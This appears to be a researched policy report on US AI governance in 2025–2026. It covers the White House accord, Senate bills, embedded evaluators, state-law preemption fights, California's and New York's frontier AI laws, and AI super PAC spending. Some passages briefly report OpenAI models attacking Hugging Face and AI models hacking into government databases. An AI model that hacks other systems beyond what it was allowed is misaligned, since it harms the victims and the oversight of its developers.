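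A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### Trump's refusal and the accord

Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, and on 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance was cautious about new rules, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. In July, David Sacks, the outside White House adviser, had already questioned the motives of the leading closed developers. The White House refused to give developers relief from antitrust law, so the second step of Amodei's plan could make little progress.

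Trump was willing to endorse promises companies made about their own conduct. On 29 September he hosted their chief executives at the White House and released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Trump called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" because "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

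The accord has four points, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders are to evaluate each company's safety work, and an independent committee of its board is to review reports on its controls.

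Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any way to enforce it. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

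The accord could help signers of the July letter if outside auditors learn how to check a company's safety work, because governments could later use the same methods to verify a slowdown. But none of the accord's four points would let anyone slow AI development across companies. It makes each company responsible for its own technology, while the signers had warned that competition keeps any single company from slowing down alone. Zuckerberg signed the accord two months after attacking his rivals' warnings, which suggests that it required little of companies that did not want to slow down.

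The government did even less about the international part of the request. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*The Star*, 2026), although he had agreed with President Xi Jinping in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help contain an accident, and regular contact might make later negotiations easier. But the hotline would not show either country whether the other was secretly racing ahead.

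### Senator Warner's bill

On the day of the White House meeting, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

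| | July letter | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would act | US government, with other countries | Each company | A new federal board |
| Main measure | Tools for slowing automated AI research | Internal controls and outside audits | Standards, safety plans, early access and incident reports |
| Effect on speed | None now, but a slowdown would be possible later | None required | Board gets models 45 days before release |
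| Enforcement | Not specified | None announced | Legally enforceable |

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state AI laws.

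The bill's failure is a poor measure of its support in the Senate. Warner needed every senator to agree, and he had almost no chance of that with a bill so new that it did not yet have a number. He probably wanted to show voters who was blocking it. Some Republicans were also interested in binding rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing before release, and Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

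Even if Warner's bill had passed, it might not have addressed part of what worried the July signers. A company can use a new model to speed up its own research for months before releasing it, so a rule that starts 45 days before release could be too late to detect recursive self-improvement. Evaluators who work inside the company have a better chance of noticing it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

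Amodei promised in his essay to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them. In October Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

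OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison accurately describes their access, but a bank examiner is backed by a regulator with legal powers. An evaluator such as METR can publish an alarming report about Anthropic but can't order it to stop training a model. METR's influence depends on whether customers, investors or officials react to what it publishes.

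Still, this is the clearest change in company conduct since the letter. It also exposes Anthropic to risk, because an outside report could embarrass the company at any time. An employee's signature on a letter that the employer has endorsed carries no comparable risk.

In November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a federal law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also slow frontier development as a whole and set limits to keep AI from completely taking over the design of its successors. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

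Amodei also explained how he thinks one company can improve the others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few conversations like this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may partly explain why OpenAI brought in assessors a month after Anthropic did. But OpenAI had also just promised outside audits in the accord, and it faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

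### How much the letter added

The incidents explain most of these events better than the letter does. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, which alarmed the administration. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a week before the letter. By late September, reports of AI models hacking into government databases were becoming common, and the public was growing more skeptical of AI.

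The accord's contents also suggest that the incidents were its main cause. The companies promised to keep their models from hacking other systems, which responds directly to what had gone wrong at OpenAI. They promised none of the international pacing tools that the letter's signers had requested. If the letter had been the main cause, the accord would probably contain at least a promise to study such tools.

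Amodei's essay probably did more than the letter to bring the subject to the White House. Three rival leaders endorsed the essay within a day, Trump attacked the idea two days later, and the meeting took place about two weeks after that. Amodei had signed the letter, but he did not say that it had persuaded him to write the essay. He did link to the letter and take his title from it, and Altman repeated the phrase, which let the chief executives talk about slowing down without sounding as if they meant stopping.

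It may also have made agreeing with Amodei safer for Altman. By September, Altman knew that his own chief scientist and hundreds of employees at rival companies had publicly supported the idea, so he was less likely to look weak by agreeing. This effect was probably small, because he had told reporters in July that he was already talking to White House officials about the need for pacing.

The administration would probably have reached a very similar accord without the letter. It had been reviewing the most advanced models since June, faced an obvious security problem, and wanted to avoid new laws. The letter drew attention to pacing and may have helped the chief executives speak up, but by early December it had not produced the international effort its signers requested.

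### Marketing, cartels and substitutes for law

Some critics think companies publish warnings because danger makes their products sound powerful. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the July signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." As the payoff table shows, a company that stops alone may lose its market without making the world much safer. That partly answers Sinofsky, but it doesn't explain why the companies could not take steps that would hurt their business less, such as letting in outside evaluators, long before September.

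Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he thinks this is a reason not to let the industry regulate itself. Amodei's essay offers some support for Karpf's suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that preserves everyone's position especially benefits whoever is ahead.

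Some evidence does not fit the theory that AI companies' warnings are marketing. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked another company led to a lawsuit and a Senate investigation, and few firms would choose that kind of publicity. Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that its products could expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies have legal reasons to be careful about what they write in a prospectus. Executives may well believe their warnings and also enjoy the attention.

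Other critics suspect the companies of wanting a cartel. The political economist Victor Menaldo said that established firms could "game" the voluntary commitments while newcomers had no say (Michigan Public, 2023). A joint slowdown would be more worrying, because companies that agree to release fewer products can usually charge more for existing ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the White House meeting that developers were "moving together as one", wording that could raise antitrust concerns.

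Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on its rules. If the limits apply only to the most capable models and a public body enforces them, smaller companies could keep catching up while the leaders wait. If every developer has to pay for expensive audits, the leaders will find it easiest to comply. The July signers asked the government to support the effort instead of asking permission to run it themselves, which is somewhat reassuring. But they didn't specify the rules, and their companies would lobby over them.

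The claim that voluntary promises forestall law is better supported in 2026 than in 2023. In 2023, the Biden administration announced that an executive order would follow the companies' commitments, and later issued one. In September 2026, Johnson pointed to the companies' "statement of principles" when reporters asked about regulation, and he did not commit to any legislation. In the accord, the companies and Trump said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

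Some people see this flexibility as an advantage, because a voluntary standard can change quickly when the technology does. Johnson said that AI had already made an earlier House report on the subject obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

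But a company that sets its own limits also decides when it has reached them. In its safety policy, OpenAI pledges to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident may have reached that level, and a week later OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the attack and executives had ignored them.

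Trump opposed regulation and Congress was already deadlocked, so the accord probably did not stop a law that was about to pass, but it did give opponents of regulation something to cite. Amodei can reply that he had asked for more than promises, because in an earlier essay he proposed binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He also said in that essay that Anthropic had helped pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Not all of the other five companies that signed the accord have supported such laws. Any federal version will also have to satisfy senators like Cruz, who want it to override state laws.

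## The campaign for a federal law overriding state AI rules

Technology companies and investors have pressed Congress since 2025 for a law that overrides state AI rules, but Congress had not passed one by the start of December 2026. They had more success fighting state bills. California's governor vetoed the strictest bill they opposed, and New York's governor signed another only after legislators agreed to cut its maximum fines by 90 percent.

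### What a federal law would override

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set minimum standards and let states add stricter rules, or it can set standards that states may not exceed. It can also forbid state rules without setting federal ones, which is what the industry's supporters tried first.

Their main argument is that fifty sets of rules would slow companies. A leader of the super PAC Leading the Future said a patchwork would "slow us in the race against China", according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. The R Street Institute warned of more than 1,000 pending state and local AI laws in *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that a ten-year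 pause would save the federal government $600 billion, as S&P Global (2025) reports. Most of the laws the pause would block did not exist yet, so the estimate depends heavily on what the group assumed states would do.

The number of pending bills also overstates the problem. States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), and most covered narrow subjects such as deepfakes and fraud. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found that only a small fraction of the bills would have imposed broad duties on AI developers.

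A better argument for preemption is that a developer can't easily sell a different model in each state, so California's rules in effect apply to everyone, including people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Opponents reply that Congress has written almost no AI rules itself, and that state experiments are worth more than uniformity while the technology is changing fast (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

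Anthropic doesn't oppose preemption in principle. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban on state rules was too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard that could replace state laws. Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, would accept preemption without new federal consumer protections for AI, because its director thinks existing laws, such as those against fraud, are enough. So the companies mostly disagree about how much federal regulation they should accept in exchange for preemption.

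### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI (section 43201(c); Hung, 2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, the ban would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing".

The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to keep the ban. State officials wrote letters against it:

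- 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May.
- 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, wrote in early June.
- 17 Republican governors wrote to the party's leaders in Congress on 27 June, four days before the vote.

A smaller group of state legislators also signed a letter with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Hester and Marcus (2025) adapted it into an article, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*.

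Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because a budget bill can avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold only if its provisions concern taxes and spending. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's protections for musicians and children. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version but withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with Cruz in the majority.

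That vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, the ban's supporters could see they would lose and had little reason to go on record for it. But Republicans held only 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to remove it.

The governors' letter probably mattered more than one would expect from its 17 signatures, because it came from the senators' own party and let a Republican oppose the ban as a defender of states' rights instead of as a critic of Trump. The signers had an interest in keeping their own powers, but they weren't trying to sell anything. Some Republican senators, such as Josh Hawley, already opposed the ban, so it might well have failed without any letters.

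### The defense bill and the executive order

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, began a $10 million campaign in late November for a federal law that would override state AI laws. At the same time, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was trying to add such a measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Neither chamber's version of the bill had contained it, and nobody had published the wording, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*.

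A coalition of technology companies lobbied for the addition with the support of David Sacks, the White House's AI chief (Bloomberg Government 2025, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*). Thirty-six attorneys general and more than 200 state legislators signed letters opposing it. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, said that preemption without federal standards would be "legislative malpractice" (Whitford 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*).

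On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for a provision overriding state AI laws. Hawley called it "a terrible provision", according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Leading the Future's $10 million campaign had been running for only about a week, so the outcome shows little about what such spending can do. But the companies' lobbyists had been at work since the spring, and this was their second defeat.

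Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal funding, and directed his advisers to draft a preemption bill. California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, both objected, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). The order can't override state laws, because only Congress or a court can do that.

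The campaign still got results in Colorado, which had passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, a court blocked the law, and state legislators advanced a narrower replacement, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Colorado had postponed the law once before, and many of its politicians disliked it, so the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

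The administration also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. It sent Utah legislators a letter calling a frontier AI bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. The letter had more effect than hundreds of signatures on an open letter usually have, because the White House could punish legislators who ignored it. But Republican primary voters later chose the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, over a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

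### The proposals of 2026

After two defeats, supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules along with it. The table draws on WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026); Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*; Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026); and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

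| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules it offers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, 20 March | Laws on AI development and others that impose "undue burdens" | A light national standard | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Audits of frontier developers and many smaller measures | Its sponsors replaced it in July |
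| FRONTIER Act, July | Laws on the catastrophic risks the act itself covers | Independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports | Introduced in the House; a sponsor was revising it on 1 December |
| Senate talks led by Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | State AI laws, with details unpublished | A duty to design against catastrophe; government power to block unsafe models | No agreement by 29 September |

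Senator Blackburn also released a draft in March that combined preemption with rules on child safety, copyright and platforms' liability. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the White House tried in June to pair preemption with child-safety rules, which many Democrats wanted. Neither proposal had become law by December, and neither had Senator Warner's bill, which Cruz had blocked.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the wording could also override three state laws on frontier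 AI developers.

Industry groups, unions and civil society organisations opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should pass it only with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

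The sponsors gave the critics much of what they wanted. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would override some state laws and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

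The Senate talks followed the same pattern. In 2025 Cruz wanted to stop state regulation and offered nothing in return, but by September 2026 he was discussing giving the government power to block AI models. Gold (2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, had concerns about the bill. Later in September, Cruz said the committee could not take it up until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

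The defeats of 2025 and the security incidents of summer 2026 explain this change better than lobbying does, since most of the companies had asked for lighter rules. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* had concluded by December 2025 that a policy of almost no AI regulation was "a political nonstarter".

### SB 1047 and its letters

The companies' opposition to state rules goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* traces today's coalitions to the fight over that bill. It covered models that took more than $100 million and a very large amount of computing power to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led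 to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill in August 2024, arguing that it would drive talent out of California and that Congress should deal with the risks the bill addressed. Google and Meta also wrote letters against it, and more than 100 startup founders signed one organised by the investment firm Y Combinator. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

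Anthropic used its letters to bargain. In July it listed the changes it wanted before it would support the bill. Legislators made several of them, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the revised bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Few company letters have so visibly changed a bill's wording. Anthropic asked for specific amendments while legislators were still rewriting the bill and wanted at least one frontier developer's support.

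On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign. Those at OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, a fairly risky step that made their support more credible. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He said it regulated models based on their size and cost, although a small model used in a hospital or power grid could be more dangerous than a large one used for customer service.

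That was a reasonable criticism, but Newsom could also have signed the bill and asked for amendments. He had to consider an industry that is central to California's economy and tax revenue, and senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had made a veto politically safer. The companies' opposition was probably decisive, since both houses had passed the bill by large margins. But much of that opposition came through letters and private arguments, and there is no good way to measure how much campaign money added.

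### A lighter law in California

After the veto, Newsom asked experts to recommend a different approach. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't make them liable for a catastrophe or require them to be able to shut down a model. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

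Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI had asked him to have California treat companies as compliant if they followed similar federal or European commitments. Legislators removed a requirement from the bill for independent audits starting in 2030.

The veto therefore delayed AI regulation in California by a year and led to a much weaker law. Companies that had called SB 1047 unworkable could accept SB 53 because it mostly requires them to publish and follow policies they already had.

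### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with large majorities from both parties. Leading the Future later targeted the bill's main author in the state assembly, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to decide, signed the bill in December on the condition that legislators amend it afterwards, as New York allows.

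| | As the legislature passed it | As Hochul signed it, with agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of mass harm | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
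| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the financial regulator |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The signed version of the law dropped its most demanding rule, a ban on releasing a dangerous model, which could have forced a company to keep a finished product off the market. It mainly requires companies to describe their precautions and follow them.

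Lower fines also leave fewer companies with a reason to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could save $2 million by skipping a required safety assessment and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. It would expect to lose $5 million under the original fine, which makes complying cheaper, but only $500,000 under the new one, which makes breaking the law cheaper unless bad publicity would cost it more than another $1.5 million.

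The industry had asked for a weaker law. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, wrote to legislators in June 2025 that the bill was unworkable. In December about 150 parents wrote to Hochul urging her to sign it unchanged, but she did not.

Hochul also had other reasons to weaken the bill. Her first proposal, to replace nearly the whole text with California's, would have let her say that New York was avoiding a patchwork of state laws. Trump had signed his executive order against state AI laws about a week earlier. She also faced an election in 2026 and needed donors. But legislators had already passed the stronger bill, so without the industry's opposition she would have had little reason to spend months rewriting it. Lobbying probably had more effect on these changes than on anything that happened in Congress.

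The rewrite was only a partial victory for the companies, since Bores and his allies kept the 72-hour deadline and gained the new office. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. New York also weakened the case for preemption by copying so much of California's law, because a developer that complies with one state's law now needs to do fairly little extra to comply with the other's.

### What the industry got for its money

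Most of the donors wanted Congress to override state AI rules without setting federal ones, and their spending did not achieve this. Two attempts failed even though the industry had a friendly president and Republicans held majorities in both chambers. This fits the research on lobbying, which found that defenders of existing policy usually win, regardless of which side has more money.

In the states, the companies were often defending the status quo, and a single governor could give them what they wanted. They stopped SB 1047 and weakened the RAISE Act this way. An official who decides alone is easier to persuade than a Senate in which several members of the president's own party object.

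Supporters of preemption can also argue that their campaign has changed the debate in Washington. A few years ago, few Democrats in Congress talked about replacing state AI laws with uniform standards. Since then, Trahan and Klobuchar, both Democrats, have negotiated over bills that would override some state laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for replacing a fifty-state patchwork with uniform standards, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

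Safety groups can reply that the companies must now concede much more to get preemption. In 2025 its supporters offered no federal rules, and now they are discussing audits and a power to block models. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, adds that if the 2025 ban on state AI rules had passed, Illinois would not have the country's first law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers. The industry's defeat also encouraged state legislators. Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, told Pluribus News that they "have a mandate now".

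The safety groups have the stronger argument about Congress. But a weak federal law that overrode strong state laws would prove the industry right, and the companies still have plenty of money to lobby over its wording.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. If so, a ban on state rules that offers Democrats nothing in return has almost no chance of passing. Republicans needed seven Democrats to reach 60 votes in the old Senate and would need 16 in the new one. They also lose control of the budget process, which in 2025 gave them a way to pass the ban with a simple majority.

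Democrats would need only four Republicans to pass a safety bill. Trump could still veto it, and even with every Democrat's vote, an override would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. He opposed regulation as recently as September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats may have to include some of the preemption the industry wants, since that is the most likely way to get his signature.

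Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act within a few months, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. That seems optimistic because Democrats are divided. The Congressional Progressive Caucus formally opposed preemption in the 2025 defense bill, while Trahan has been willing to accept some preemption in exchange for federal rules. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that the party will fracture because so many different kinds of Democrats won.

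Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause models when a developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk. Companies that fought SB 1047 would have struggled to accept that in 2024. They may now prefer it to waiting, since New York's law takes effect on 1 January, California will soon certify independent evaluators, and any delay in passing a federal law gives other states time to write their own.

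## AI super PACs in the 2026 primaries and the New York race

While Congress argued over preemption, two networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, including $21.3 million on one Manhattan race. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's main author in the state assembly, and Public First supported him. Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law.

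### Who pays for each network

Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million in the super PAC Leading the Future's federal filings through 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

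Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. By July 2026 the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to the tracking site Citation Needed. Almost all of the opposition spending, about $8 million, targeted Bores.

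Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival network. It centers on the nonprofit Public First Action and includes three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First works with both parties.

Meta spends company money, mainly on state politics. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which opposes state AI bills. It put another $65 million into Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats, according to Axios. A Meta-backed committee also spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, The Texas Tribune reported. Meta owns data center campuses there, and state legislators plan to take up data centers in 2027.

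### Company money and personal money

As far as the public record shows, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paid for the advertisements about Bores, although headlines often call the two networks theirs. OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs, and the Brockmans gave their own money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts to industry groups before the midterms, but that total combines company and personal money.

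Anthropic gave company money only to the nonprofit Public First Action, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said the group would push for transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It would also oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic says the group may not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. Four days before the second gift, the group announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

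Public First had enough money from other donors to pay for its campaign. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios. That leaves about $60 million from others, most of whom the public can't identify. Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google and X. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the affiliated super PAC.

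In April, Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that can give directly to candidates. Each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

The sums the networks announce are much larger than the sums they have spent.

| Network | Announced | Received, according to filings | Spent on federal candidates by the end of June |
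|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $125 million | $75.5 million by 31 March | More than $24 million |
| Public First | More than $80 million by the end of June | $9.2 million in its three super PACs, in filings available by July | About $20 million |

The spending figures come from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Public First's super PACs appear to have spent more than they received because committees report large advertising purchases within days but list their donors later. Leading the Future told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, yet its main super PAC reported receiving only $50.1 million that year. Gifts to its nonprofit or unpaid pledges could explain the difference. An announced total may frighten opponents even if the group never spends it.

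### How far apart the networks are

Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the group doesn't oppose all state laws and that it supports the version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed. The group opposed Bores largely because he had wanted the stricter version.

Public First wants to keep state laws for now, but Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". The networks therefore disagree mainly about how strict a federal law should be before it replaces state laws.

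The two networks' choice of candidates narrows the difference between them further. Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) reports that Think Big endorsed Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who had proposed new rules for AI in housing, employment and credit. In Texas, Public First's Republican committee spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, who wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and hoped to enact President Trump's AI framework, which recommends overriding state rules. Neither network can have chosen these candidates purely for their positions on AI, so both were probably also trying to gain political allies.

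### Little-known candidates in safe seats

Both networks often support candidates in districts where one party almost always wins in November, so the winner of that party's primary is almost certain to enter Congress. Retirements and new district boundaries had left many such seats open in Texas. American Mission spent about $747,000 helping Chris Gober win the Republican nomination for one of them, and the group provided nearly half of all advertising spending on his behalf. It also spent about $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who won her primary too. The research on advertising suggests that spending on these primaries is a good use of money.

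The advertisements rarely mention AI. American Mission's ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was praise for his support for investing in technology to "defeat China". Steinmann's ad promised "American innovation" along with support for the police and a lower cost of living. The committees' names don't mention AI either.

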